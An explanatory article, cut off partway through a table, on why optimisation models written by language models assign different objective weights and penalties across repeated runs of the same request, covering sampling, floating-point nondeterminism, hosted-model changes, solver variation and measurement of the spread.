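# Run-to-run variability of objective weights in optimisation models written by language models

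## What are objective weights, and why does a language model have to invent them?

An optimisation model is a mathematical description of a decision. Its variables represent the available choices, its constraints rule out unacceptable combinations of them, and its objective is a formula that scores each remaining combination. A program called a solver then searches for the combination with the best score. Hospitals use these models to plan nurses' shifts, and delivery companies use them to assign orders to couriers.

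Writing an optimisation model takes training. *OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of users of the commercial solver Gurobi had advanced degrees. Large language models offer a way around the shortage of experts. A planner describes the problem in ordinary sentences, and the language model writes the formulation (the variables, constraints and objective) and code that a solver can run. Researchers call this autoformulation.

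The planner's sentences may not contain everything the formulation needs, though. Planners often have two conflicting goals and say only that one matters more. To add the goals into one score, a solver has to multiply each by a number, called an objective weight. When the planner leaves the weights out, the language model has to supply them, and it may supply different ones the next time somebody runs the same request.

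### Constraints, penalties and priorities

Much of the work on autoformulation deals with mixed-integer linear programs, which have the general form

$$\min_x \ \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} x_j \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where some of the $x_j$ must be whole numbers. (The full form also has equality constraints.) In a production plan, $x_j$ might be the quantity of product $j$, $c_j$ its unit cost, $a_{ij}$ the hours that one unit needs on machine $i$, and $b_i$ the hours available on that machine. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues use the word "parameter" for any numeric coefficient of this sort. The solver chooses the $x_j$, but the parameters have to be in place before it starts.

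The constraints in this formula are all hard constraints, which every acceptable solution must meet. Soft constraints are wishes that people would give up if meeting them made the plan too much worse in other ways. A hospital must cover every shift, for instance, but it can assign nights to a nurse who would rather not work them. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, write a hard constraint as $h_j(x) \le 0$ and give each soft constraint a violation function $v_i(x)$, which is zero when the plan $x$ satisfies the wish and grows as the plan departs from it.

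The violations then have to influence the decision somehow. The usual device is a weighted sum, an objective that multiplies each goal $f_r$ by a weight $\lambda_r$ and adds the results:

$$\min_x \ \sum_r \lambda_r f_r(x).$$

For soft constraints the weighted sum generally takes the penalty form

$$\min_x \ f_0(x) + \sum_i w_i v_i(x), \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

in which $f_0$ is a base objective such as cost, and the penalty $w_i$ is the weight on each unit by which the plan violates wish $i$. The base objective has a weight of one here, so a penalty reads as a price. If $f_0$ is in dollars and $v_i$ counts late orders, then $w_i$ is the number of dollars that it is worth spending to prevent one late order.

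Lexicographic order does without prices. It sorts the soft constraints into tiers, adds up the violations in each tier $k$ to get $V_k(x)$, and minimises the tiers strictly in order of priority:

$$\operatorname*{lex\,min}_x \ \big(V_1(x), \dots, V_K(x), f_0(x)\big).$$

The solver first finds the smallest possible $V_1$. Among the plans that reach it, the solver minimises $V_2$, and so on down the tiers, using cost last to break any remaining ties. No gain on a lower tier, however large, can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. The planner therefore doesn't have to choose any weights, but this is an extreme assumption about the planner's goals. Most people who call punctuality more important than cost would still refuse to spend a fortune on one parcel. A weighted sum is a more natural fit for them, but it needs numerical weights.

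### From the request to the solver

In OptiMUS-0.3, a system built by AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, a language model reads the problem description, extracts the parameters, and writes a plain sentence for the objective and for each constraint. It turns each of these into mathematics and then into a snippet of Python. The system combines the snippets into one program and runs it with Gurobi. If the program crashes, the language model receives the error message and has up to five attempts to fix the program.

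This repair loop cannot detect an arbitrary weight, because a program with an arbitrary weight still runs. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues also assume that the description contains all the information the model needs, though they acknowledge that real users may give ambiguous or incomplete descriptions.

Some of what a request leaves out can be inferred from what it says. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production plan with 15,000 available hours, which implies that the plan may not use more than that. But a demand of 1,000 units leaves open whether the factory must meet the demand exactly or may deliver part of it later, and if it may, whether lateness is penalised.

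Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, separate the two sorts of number with a system that marks each number in the generated code as known if it appears in the request and as guessed if the language model supplied it. Costs, capacities and demands are mostly known, at least when the planner has been careful. If the request lacks a required number, Sadeghi and colleagues write, a language model can only stop or guess. Code containing a plausible guess still runs.

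There is some direct evidence that language models guess missing values. *OptiMind* (2025) describes a benchmark problem that listed the cost of sending one aircraft on each of two routes, followed by "and so on". When data of this kind were missing, OpenAI's o-series models made up reasonable values. The researchers then added such values to the problem descriptions and checked the results by hand. They also found and corrected by hand a facility location problem that asked for minimum cost and maximum coverage without specifying how to trade one against the other. In *TriVAL* (2026), guessing is a built-in step of the pipeline. One component lists the ambiguities in a request, another chooses an interpretation of each based on context and standard modelling conventions, and a later check tests whether the interpretation is consistent with the description. This check rules out few values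 for a penalty, because a great many are consistent with "avoid this if you can".

Missing weights are also harder to fill in than missing costs. A planner who forgot to mention the price of an aircraft on a route can look it up in a contract or a spreadsheet. Sadeghi and colleagues assume in their formal problem that every missing number has a true value, including penalties, but a planner who says "avoid late orders where possible" may not have a dollar figure in mind. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, point out that decision-makers may discover what they want only after they see concrete proposals.

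Drossman and colleagues describe two versions of a school principal who is helping to choose new start times for ten schools. In one, the principal talks like an analyst, asking to spread the students across the start times and keep changes to the schedule small, with "twice the weight" on the first goal. In the other, the principal mentions worries about buses, disruption and early mornings but doesn't give any of them a weight.

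Even the effect of "twice the weight" depends on the units and scales of the goals. The first goal is the number of students in the busiest of three time slots, which is at least 1,953 of the 5,857 students. The second is an average change in minutes, which can hardly exceed 100. Unless somebody rescales the goals, the student count will far outweigh the minutes whether its weight is two or one. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), which describes a conversational planning tool from the delivery platform Just Eat Takeaway, gives this dependence on units and scales as one reason why people find numerical weights so hard to interpret.

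Ordinary language conveys the order of weights better than their size. Goel and colleagues, who built a benchmark of soft-constraint problems, took nurse-scheduling data with published weights of 1, 2, 3 and 100 and replaced the weights with the phrases "slightly prefers", "prefers", "strongly prefers" and "far more serious". A reader can recover the ranking from these phrases, but "far more serious" could mean 20 or 1,000 as well as 100.

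### A delivery example

Suppose a company writes: "keep delivery costs down, but avoid late orders where possible". A realistic formulation would have variables for every order and vehicle, but five finished plans are enough to show what happens. The objective is cost plus a penalty $w$ for each late order,

$$\min_{p} \ \text{cost}(p) + w \cdot \text{late}(p), \qquad p \in \{A, B, E, C, D\},$$

and the only hard constraint is that the company picks exactly one plan. The last two columns give each plan's score under two penalties that a language model might choose.

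| Plan | Cost ($) | Late orders | Score with $w = 30$ | Score with $w = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 10 | 1300 | 2000 |
| B | 1100 | 5 | **1250** | 1600 |
| E | 1200 | 4 | 1320 | 1600 |
| C | 1250 | 2 | 1310 | **1450** |
| D | 1600 | 0 | 1600 | 1600 |

With a penalty of $30, the solver returns plan B, in which the company spends $1100 and delivers five orders late. With a penalty of $100, it returns plan C, in which the company spends $1250 and delivers two late. The penalty at which the best plan changes, called a breakpoint, is somewhere between $30 and $100.

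The request provides no basis for choosing. It contains the costs and the counts of late orders (or the data to compute them) and indicates that lateness is bad, but it doesn't contain the weights 30 or 100, or anything from which to derive them. None of the five plans is worse than another on both cost and lateness, because each plan in the table costs more and has fewer late orders than the one above it.

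The wording of the request doesn't settle which plan is best. One could take "where possible" literally and put lateness first in a lexicographic order. This gives plan D, because it is possible to avoid every late order, at $1600. One could equally put cost first, because the request mentions it first, and get plan A. Both readings are extreme, and each uses one of the two objectives only to break ties.

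There is also no neutral default. Even the effect of equal weights depends on how the goals are scaled. When a user of Ceyhan's system asks for a solution that balances two goals equally, the system assigns weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If equal weights are applied to the raw numbers in the table, one late order counts the same as one dollar, which selects plan A. In Ceyhan's worked example, the solver first rescales each goal by its range. Here the costs span $600 and the late orders span 10, so after rescaling, equal weights amount to a penalty of $60 per late order, which selects plan C. With rescaling, the result also depends on which plans are on the list. If plan D is removed, the same rule implies a penalty of $31.25 and selects plan B, even though no one would have chosen D.

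### Errors, rewritings and open trade-offs

Two runs of the same request can produce different formulations for various reasons, only some of which involve weights.

A formulation that contradicts the request is an error. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such errors in detail, and several of them concern how a formulation combines goals. A language model may soften a hard constraint, so that the plan can break a safety rule and incur a penalty. It may turn a preference into a requirement, which can leave no acceptable plan. It may replace a stated lexicographic order with a weighted sum and an arbitrary weight. It may add minutes of delay to money without converting between them. If the delivery company had written "no order may be late", a formulation with a $30 penalty would be the first kind of error, and the company would find five late orders in a plan that should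 have had none.

Other formulations look different but are equivalent. One run might minimise cost plus 30 times the number of late orders, and another might minimise ten times the cost plus 300 times the number of late orders. The best score rises from 1250 to 12,500, but the plans keep the same ranking, with B first. Writing the costs in cents and the penalty as 3000 also leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so anyone comparing weights across runs has to convert them to a common scale first. Li and colleagues explicitly do not count equivalent reformulations as errors.

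Comparing the solver's output is a poor way to tell these cases apart. *SOVER* (2026) shows that different formulations can share an optimal value and an optimal solution, and that equivalent ones can differ in optimal value when the objective is scaled. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) therefore gives no single verdict on whether two formulations match, and checks separately whether they accept the same solutions, rank them in the same order, reach the same optimal value, and have the same optimal solutions. In the delivery example, suppose a run replaces the penalty with a limit of two late orders. The cheapest plan within the limit is C, with an optimal value of 1250. The $30 penalty gives plan B the same value, so a test that compares optimal values would treat the two formulations as equivalent, even though the chosen plans use different vans.

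Two formulations can produce the same plan even when only one of them is wrong. A run that omits lateness produces plan A, but so does a run that includes lateness with a low penalty of $10. Li and colleagues found that, for some of the language models they tested, up to 31.1% of the formulations with the right optimal value still contained an error.

Formulations with penalties of $30 and $100 accept the same plans but rank them differently: B comes ahead of C at $30, and the order reverses at $100. This difference is neither a rewriting nor an error. Zhu and Xu's ranking check would detect it, but the check compares a formulation with a reference model that somebody has declared correct, and the delivery request does not determine a reference. Li and colleagues list wrongly set weights among their errors. In one of their examples, management says "cost first, emissions second" and gets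 weights that fail to reflect that priority, whereas the delivery company stated no priority for the weights to contradict.

A penalty of one cent would technically include lateness but have almost no effect in practice, and most readers would say it fails to follow the request. However, a wide range of less extreme penalties would all be faithful to what the company wrote.

Asking about the structure of the problem does not settle the weights. Ge and colleagues call a request complete when every plausible way of filling in the missing business facts leads to the same formulation structure, meaning the same kinds of variables, constraints and objective. Once the delivery company has agreed to "cost plus a penalty per late order", its request can pass that test while the size of the penalty remains open. If the language model then writes 30 into the code without asking, it makes what Ge and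 colleagues call a silent assumption, which means treating an unconfirmed value as settled. Another run that writes 100 makes the same kind of assumption, and the company would pay $150 more for three fewer late orders without having said whether that was worth it.

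## Why can the same request produce different weights on a second run?

A language model writes a formulation one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine how probable each token is as the next one. The program running the model picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. A missing penalty gets its value in the same way as the rest of the formulation.

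### Sampling and temperature

Usually the program picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out. The formula breaks down at $T=0$, where programs by convention take the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding.

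Suppose the model in the delivery example has just written "late penalty =" and that, at temperature 1, the next number is 100 with probability 50%, 30 with probability 30% and 10 with probability 20%. (These probabilities are made up.) Changing the temperature changes them as follows.

| Penalty | Plan the solver returns | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | C | 65.8% | 50% | 41.5% |
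| $30 | B | 23.7% | 30% | 32.2% |
| $10 | A | 10.5% | 20% | 26.3% |

At temperature 1, two runs would write different penalties 62% of the time. Halving the temperature only brings this down to 50%.

The random choices that matter most may come well before the penalty. The probability of a whole text $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is a product,

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{request}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid \text{request},\, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}),$$

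so each token depends on everything before it. Suppose one run starts by rating both goals on a scale from 0 to 10. It might then give cost a 5 and lateness an 8, and minimise five times the cost plus eight times the number of late orders. That is a penalty of $1.60 per late order, and the solver returns plan A, with ten late orders. If the run had also rescaled each goal by its range, the same 5 and 8 would amount to a penalty of $96, and the solver would return plan C. A run that starts with "penalty in dollars per late order" would probably never write an 8 at all. All three runs treat lateness as important, but they commit to different scales, and the later numbers have to fit.

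Gurobi's *A deeper look*, a guide to optimisation modelling with language models, warns that the same prompt will generally give a different output each time. It recommends a template that has the model state the problem mathematically before writing any code, partly because the model can then build on its own earlier text. The template makes responses more uniform, but it contains no instruction on how to combine conflicting goals, so the weights can still vary from run to run.

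### Rounding at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it ought to produce the same formulation every time. It often doesn't, because of how computers add. They store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, which means that the order of the additions can change the result. In double precision, a standard 64-bit format,

$$(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1, \qquad\text{but}\qquad 10^{16} + (-10^{16} + 1) = 0.$$

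Near $10^{16}$, the numbers that this format can store are 2 apart. The computer therefore rounds $-10^{16}+1$ to $-10^{16}$, and the 1 disappears.

Language models commonly run in much coarser formats, such as BF16, which uses 16 bits per number and stores only seven binary digits after the first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, the BF16 result is about 1.0078. If 1 comes second, both small numbers are lost to rounding and the result is exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same answer in either order.

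Errors of this size rarely matter when one token is far more probable than the rest, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. A near-tie seems likely when the model fills in a missing penalty, since nothing in the delivery request favours 30 over 100.

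Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that timing differences between the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) are mostly not the reason the order of the additions changes between runs. A GPU has many cores working at once, and a common explanation is that it adds their results in whatever order they finish. However, repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits each time, and the calculations that a language model uses to produce text almost never depend on which core finishes first.

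A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The server's GPU routines split up long sums differently depending on the batch size. The delivery company's request can therefore go through a slightly different calculation at nine in the morning than at midnight, and the person who wrote it has no way of knowing whether it did.

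Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

One changed token can greatly alter the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in batches of varying size. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching text. In a formulation, the first difference could be a harmless variable name, or it could be the word "priority" in one run and "penalty" in the other.

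Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunities to diverge between runs. Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation across the 12 settings of 9.15 percentage points in accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems and more than 9,000 tokens in answer length. In FP32, both figures were zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.71 points in BF16. The AIME set contains only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. All four models in the study are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages might depend on model size even though the mechanism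 doesn't.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, processing 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Yuan and colleagues instead propose storing the model in 16-bit precision and calculating in 32-bit, which makes near-ties much less likely to flip but doesn't rule it out.

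Two widely used programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted fixed ordering. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. Gond and colleagues found that this approach can slow a busy server. With 11 requests in progress, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415, because all 11 had to use the slower routines. Their system generates text in the fast, unrepeatable way, then checks it in blocks of fixed size and goes back to the last matching token when it finds a discrepancy. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines but controls the batch sizes they receive, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than routines whose results don't depend on batch size.

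The repeatable modes can also fail. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit by bit while varying the batches, the splitting of long prompts and the reuse of earlier calculations. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's repeatable mode passed every test. On Gemma3-4B, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes failed some comparisons of every kind. In one configuration of vLLM, only 193 of 296 pairs matched when the batch changed. A mismatch in the bits need not change any token, so these figures overstate how often a user would notice. Qin and colleagues also built their own system and formally proved that it is repeatable under stated assumptions. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

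When the arithmetic is this reliable, random sampling is repeatable too, because the draws come from a pseudorandom generator. The same starting number, or seed, gives the same draws at any temperature. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can set both the seed and the temperature.

Users of the leading hosted models have less control. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature or top_p, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, including Opus 5, return an error if a user changes either setting from its default. Anthropic's *Migration guide* adds that on earlier models temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the older GPT-5.2 accepts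 a temperature when its reasoning is off, though reasoning models generally don't.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't report token probabilities either. A planner therefore can't look up how close 30 came to 100, and has to repeat the request and count. And by default, Claude Opus 5 returns its reasoning as an empty field, so a planner may see a penalty of 8 without the passage that introduced a scale from 0 to 10. (Users can ask for a summary of the reasoning.)

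Repeatability helps with debugging and audits, but it doesn't make a penalty more likely to be right. If one seed always gives a penalty of $30 and another always gives $100, the company still has no reason to prefer either seed.

### Changes to hosted models

When weeks pass between two runs, the model may have changed, because providers can switch some model names to different models. OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it four times between late June and late November 2026. A program that uses this name gets the new model without being edited, so the person running it may not notice. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

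A more specific model name doesn't rule out changes. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models processed images. It kept the same names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix should not affect a text-only delivery request, but a request with a photographed route map could get a different formulation the following day.

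The hardware and software that run a model can change too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the things that alter low-level numerical behaviour. If a language model is almost equally likely to write either of two penalties, moving it to newer GPUs could change which one it writes, even if its parameters stay the same.

Differences in default settings can also change the weights when a customer switches models. A request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Opus 5. Anthropic also changed how many tokens each "effort" setting allows between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. A company that edits only the model's name in its program therefore can't tell whether a new penalty comes from the model or from these settings.

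### Different structures

Runs can differ in how they combine the goals, as well as in the size of the penalty. Given the delivery request, one run might write a weighted sum, another a lexicographic order with lateness first, and a third a hard constraint that forbids late orders. A single early word, such as "penalise", "prioritise" or "prohibit", could determine which of these formulations the model writes.

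Replacing a $30 penalty with the lexicographic order sharply raises the weight on late orders, because the company will then pay any amount to prevent one, instead of at most $30. For the five plans in the delivery example, any penalty above $175 gives the same result as the lexicographic order, because moving from plan C to plan D costs $350 and prevents two late orders. The switch therefore has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by about six or more, and it moves the company from plan B to plan D.

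However, no fixed penalty reproduces the lexicographic ordering in general. If preventing the last late order costs $2,000 on another day, a $176 penalty leaves that order late, but the lexicographic ordering still prevents the delay.

The hard constraint also selects plan D. If a van breaks down and plan D becomes impossible, the solver finds no acceptable plan with the hard constraint and returns nothing, while the lexicographic order falls back on plan C, which has the fewest late orders among the remaining plans. The $30 penalty still selects plan B.

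A hard constraint can also set a limit above zero, in which case it may not correspond to any penalty. If a run allows at most four late orders, the cheapest acceptable plan is E. No penalty makes a weighted sum select E, because E beats plan C only if the penalty is below $25 and beats plan B only if the penalty is above $100.

Comparing runs only by their penalties misses the runs that handle lateness in another way. In a hypothetical set of 20 runs, 14 write a penalty between $30 and $40, four put lateness first, and two forbid late orders. The 14 penalties are close together and all lead to plan B. The other six runs have no penalty to compare, and they lead to plan D, which costs $500 more.

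*OptArgus* counts such switches as errors when they contradict a stated instruction. The delivery company gave no instruction about structure, so its three formulations would be different readings of a vague sentence rather than errors.

### Round numbers

Some penalties may recur from run to run because they are familiar numbers. Many programmers set their random seed to 42, for example, and Gond and colleagues named their system LLM-42 after this habit. The largest of the nurse-scheduling weights that Goel and colleagues used was a round 100. A language model learns by predicting text that people have written, so it would plausibly give 100 a higher probability than 87 when it fills in a missing penalty.

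Agreement between runs can make the penalties look more stable than the evidence warrants. If 95 out of 100 runs produce a penalty of 100 for a late order, the agreement may reflect what textbooks and example programs usually contain. It doesn't show that the company is willing to pay $100 to prevent a late order.

Changing the units is one way to tell whether the penalty is based on what lateness costs the company. If the company lists its costs in cents instead of dollars, a penalty derived from them should go from 100 to 10,000. If the language model still writes 100 on every run, the number is stable, but the penalty has dropped to one dollar and the solver returns plan A.

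Round-number penalties can also create ties. With a penalty of $50, plan B scores $1100 + 5 \times 50 = 1350$ and plan C scores $1250 + 2 \times 50 = 1350$. Both are optimal, so a solver can correctly return either.

### Variation in the solver

A company that solves the same formulation twice with a $50 penalty might therefore get plan B once and plan C once. A different solver version or variable order can change which of the tied plans the solver finds first.

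Tolerances have a similar effect. For a large problem, proving that a plan is optimal can take far longer than finding it, so solvers stop once the best plan found is provably close to optimal. Closeness is measured by the gap, which is the difference between that plan's score and the best score the solver has not ruled out, as a share of the plan's score. With a $30 penalty, plan B is optimal at 1250, plan A scores 1300 and plan C scores 1310. Once the solver has ruled out scores below 1250, the gaps of plans A and C are at most 3.8% and 4.6%, so if the company accepts a gap of 5%, the solver may stop at any of the three.

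A time limit makes the result depend on the machine's speed. In *Same model, same parameters, but different solutions*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, a user describes solving one large problem three times with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Gurobi prints a fingerprint of each model, and all three were identical. One run ended with a score of 53,456 and the other two with 53,779, where lower is better. A respondent pointed out that all three runs had followed the same path at different speeds: one reached a gap of 1.14% after 501 seconds, while the others needed more than 1,700. The most likely explanation was that other jobs were competing for the processor. The best run had completed about 1,213 of Gurobi's "work units", which measure computation rather than time, compared with 335 and 334 for the others.

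The same user had a second problem on which one run found a solution and two ran out of memory. The person who replied attributed the difference to a step in which several algorithms race to solve a simplified version of the problem, and agreed that a deterministic version of this step should give identical results. But the user's logs already list a "deterministic concurrent" method for all three runs. The logs also contain a warning about possible non-determinism after an error, so a memory limit can apparently cause variation even with that method.

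Time limits can also make equivalent formulations appear to disagree. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5's formulations with expert formulations of the same problems. In one case both had the same optimal value, but Gurobi took about 236 times as long to solve GPT-5.5's version. If the expert's version took ten seconds, GPT-5.5's would take about 39 minutes, and a 30-minute limit would stop the solver before it finished. The company might then get a worse plan from GPT-5.5's version.

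To rule out solver variation, the company should save the formulation from each run and solve each saved file several times with the same solver version, settings and machine. It should let the solver run until the optimality gap is very small, or cap the run by work units rather than seconds. If one file still gives different plans, the language model did not cause that difference.

When two plans tie, a solver may consistently return plan B from one file and plan C from another, although both are optimal in each. The company can also check for this by scoring both plans under both objectives. If both files contain a $50 penalty, perhaps with the variables in a different order, B and C score 1350 in each, so the change of plan came from the solver. If the penalties are $30 and $100, plan B is better by 60 under the first and plan C by 150 under the second, so the change came from the weights.

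## How much do formulations and weights vary when nothing but the run changes?

Only the ratio between the weights affects the plan, so a measure of how much weights vary between runs should compare the rate at which each formulation trades one goal for another, such as dollars per late order.

### Converting weights to a common scale

Suppose a run divides each goal by its range, $R_c$ dollars for cost and $R_l$ late orders for lateness, and then gives cost the weight $\lambda_c$ and lateness the weight $\lambda_l$. (For a run that uses the raw numbers, set both ranges to 1.) Dividing the whole objective by $\lambda_c/R_c$ leaves a weight of one on cost, and the weight on lateness becomes a penalty in dollars per late order:

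$$w = \frac{\lambda_l}{\lambda_c}\cdot\frac{R_c}{R_l}.$$

This is why weights of 0.5 and 0.5 could mean a penalty of $1, $60 or $31.25 in the delivery example, depending on whether and how a run rescales the goals. Comparing only the weights would suggest that three such runs agree, although they select three different plans.

Different weights can also represent the same trade-off. One run might give raw cost a weight of 1 and raw lateness a weight of 30, while another gives rescaled cost a weight of 2 and rescaled lateness a weight of 1. The first seems to favour punctuality and the second low cost, but both charge $30 per late order.

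The conversion works only if both runs penalise the same quantity. If one run penalises late orders and another penalises minutes of lateness, no single number converts between the two penalties unless every late order is equally late. At $2 a minute, an order that arrives 15 minutes late costs $30 and one that arrives an hour late costs $120. These runs have different goals, so recording them as different weights for one goal would be misleading.

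Sometimes the unit is unclear. In *BBOWP-Bench*, Yamada, Hiroshima and colleagues (2026) described a crash box (a car part that absorbs energy in a collision) to four language models without giving any dimensions or scales. All four models varied the wall thickness. Three used ranges within 0.8 to 5.0, while GPT-5 mini used 0.0005 to 0.02, which would make sense in metres (0.5 to 20 millimetres). The test program accepted only values from 0.7 to 3.0, so nothing in GPT-5 mini's range was valid.

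Weights that add up to one are hard to compare by eye. With the raw delivery numbers, raising the weight on lateness from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the penalty from $1 to $9, but plan A stays best. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the penalty from $49 to $99, and the best plan changes from B to C.

It is therefore better to compare penalties than weights, and to do so on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from $10 to $30 is the same size as the step from $30 to $90. Averaging logarithms also gives the same result whether penalties are expressed in dollars per late order or late orders per dollar. Suppose two runs produce penalties of $10 and $100 per late order. Their ordinary average is $55, which selects plan C. Expressed as 0.1 and 0.01 late orders per dollar, the same penalties average 0.055, which is $18.18 per late order and selects plan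 A. Averaging the logarithms gives $31.62 per late order and selects plan B in both cases.

Taking the logarithm of each penalty expresses the spread as a factor rather than an amount. For penalties of $10, $30 and $100, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1.15, so a typical run's penalty differs from the geometric mean of $31 by a factor of about 3.2. A penalty of zero has no logarithm, and a run with a lexicographic order or a hard constraint has no penalty, so those runs need a separate count. With three or more goals, one can convert every weight into the same unit, such as dollars, and compare them one at a time.

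### Keeping everything else the same

Two requests with the same wording can give the model different inputs, because a chat service with a memory may add details from earlier conversations. The second run could then copy the penalty from the first. To guard against this, Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, turned off ChatGPT's memory and opened new accounts for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

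Software can also save a response and return it when the same request is repeated, which makes the runs look perfectly stable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) bypassed saved responses when repeating a set of judgements. Without a log of model versions, a change of model can be mistaken for variation between runs. In another repeat test, the same paper logged the version that answered each of 2,250 requests, and it was the same every time.

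### Repeated requests that state the objective

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, on ten classes of operations research (OR) problem. These covered inventory, queueing networks (where a server has to choose which queue to work on next) and assortment (where a shop has to choose which products to offer). Each prompt left no doubt about the objective, since it contained the full mathematical problem, along with broad ranges for the parameters. The model had to return an algorithm that would work for every instance of the class. Baek sent each prompt ten times and compared the results with the best method that earlier papers had reported for the same instances.

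In most classes the ten algorithms performed almost equally well. For two inventory problems in which customers leave if the product is out of stock, the average cost differed by less than 1.3 percentage points between runs. For one assortment problem, nine algorithms matched the best earlier revenue to the precision Baek reports, and the tenth was defective. The widest spread was 6.8 points, for an inventory problem with several levels of stock. Baek had only two instances of that problem, so a poor result on one moves the average a lot. Across all ten classes, 3 of the 100 algorithms failed to produce valid results.

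For one small queueing network, all ten algorithms used dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into smaller steps. They implemented it differently and stopped calculating at different points, but all came within 0.7% of the lowest possible cost.

One likely reason is that the model could check its work. Baek let it run Python code while answering, so it could test a draft algorithm against the stated objective. In a single run without this tool, the algorithm for the same queueing network was 9.74% above the lowest cost, compared with 0.003% in the main run. The tool made much less difference for inventory and assortment. The model can't check its choice of a missing penalty in this way. It can run the delivery formulation with $30 and with $100 and compare the resulting plans, but the request gives it no way to tell which penalty is better.

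In an older experiment, the requests also contained everything the formulation needed. Talebi (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models*, tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature zero on stochastic problems, in which some quantities, such as demand, are uncertain when the planner makes the first decisions. Talebi ran two instances of one such problem ten times and compared the variables, constraints and objective in the code with those of a reference formulation.

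Talebi reports that the score for the objective hardly changed from run to run, while the scores for the constraints varied and were often close to zero. Errors that stopped the code from running varied most. It is hard to tell how good the stable objectives were, because Talebi describes their scores in the repeated runs as consistently high but also reports scores below 20 out of 100 for objectives in every category of problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far behind current models, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

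### Repeated requests with missing information

Yamada and colleagues varied how much the language model had to fill in for itself. Their benchmark consists of black-box problems, whose objectives nobody can write as a formula. Tuning a machine-learning program, for example, requires trying out settings and seeing how well the program performs. The language model decides which settings to vary, over what ranges, and which search algorithm to use.

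Each task has three descriptions. The "easy" one lists every setting and its range, the "intermediate" one gives partial clues, and the "hard" one gives only the background and the goal. For three tasks, Yamada and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 each write three formulations from each description, at temperature 1. They scored each formulation by the share of 2,000 random formulations that did no better.

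The table shows the standard deviation of the score across the three formulations, averaged over the four models.

| Task | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
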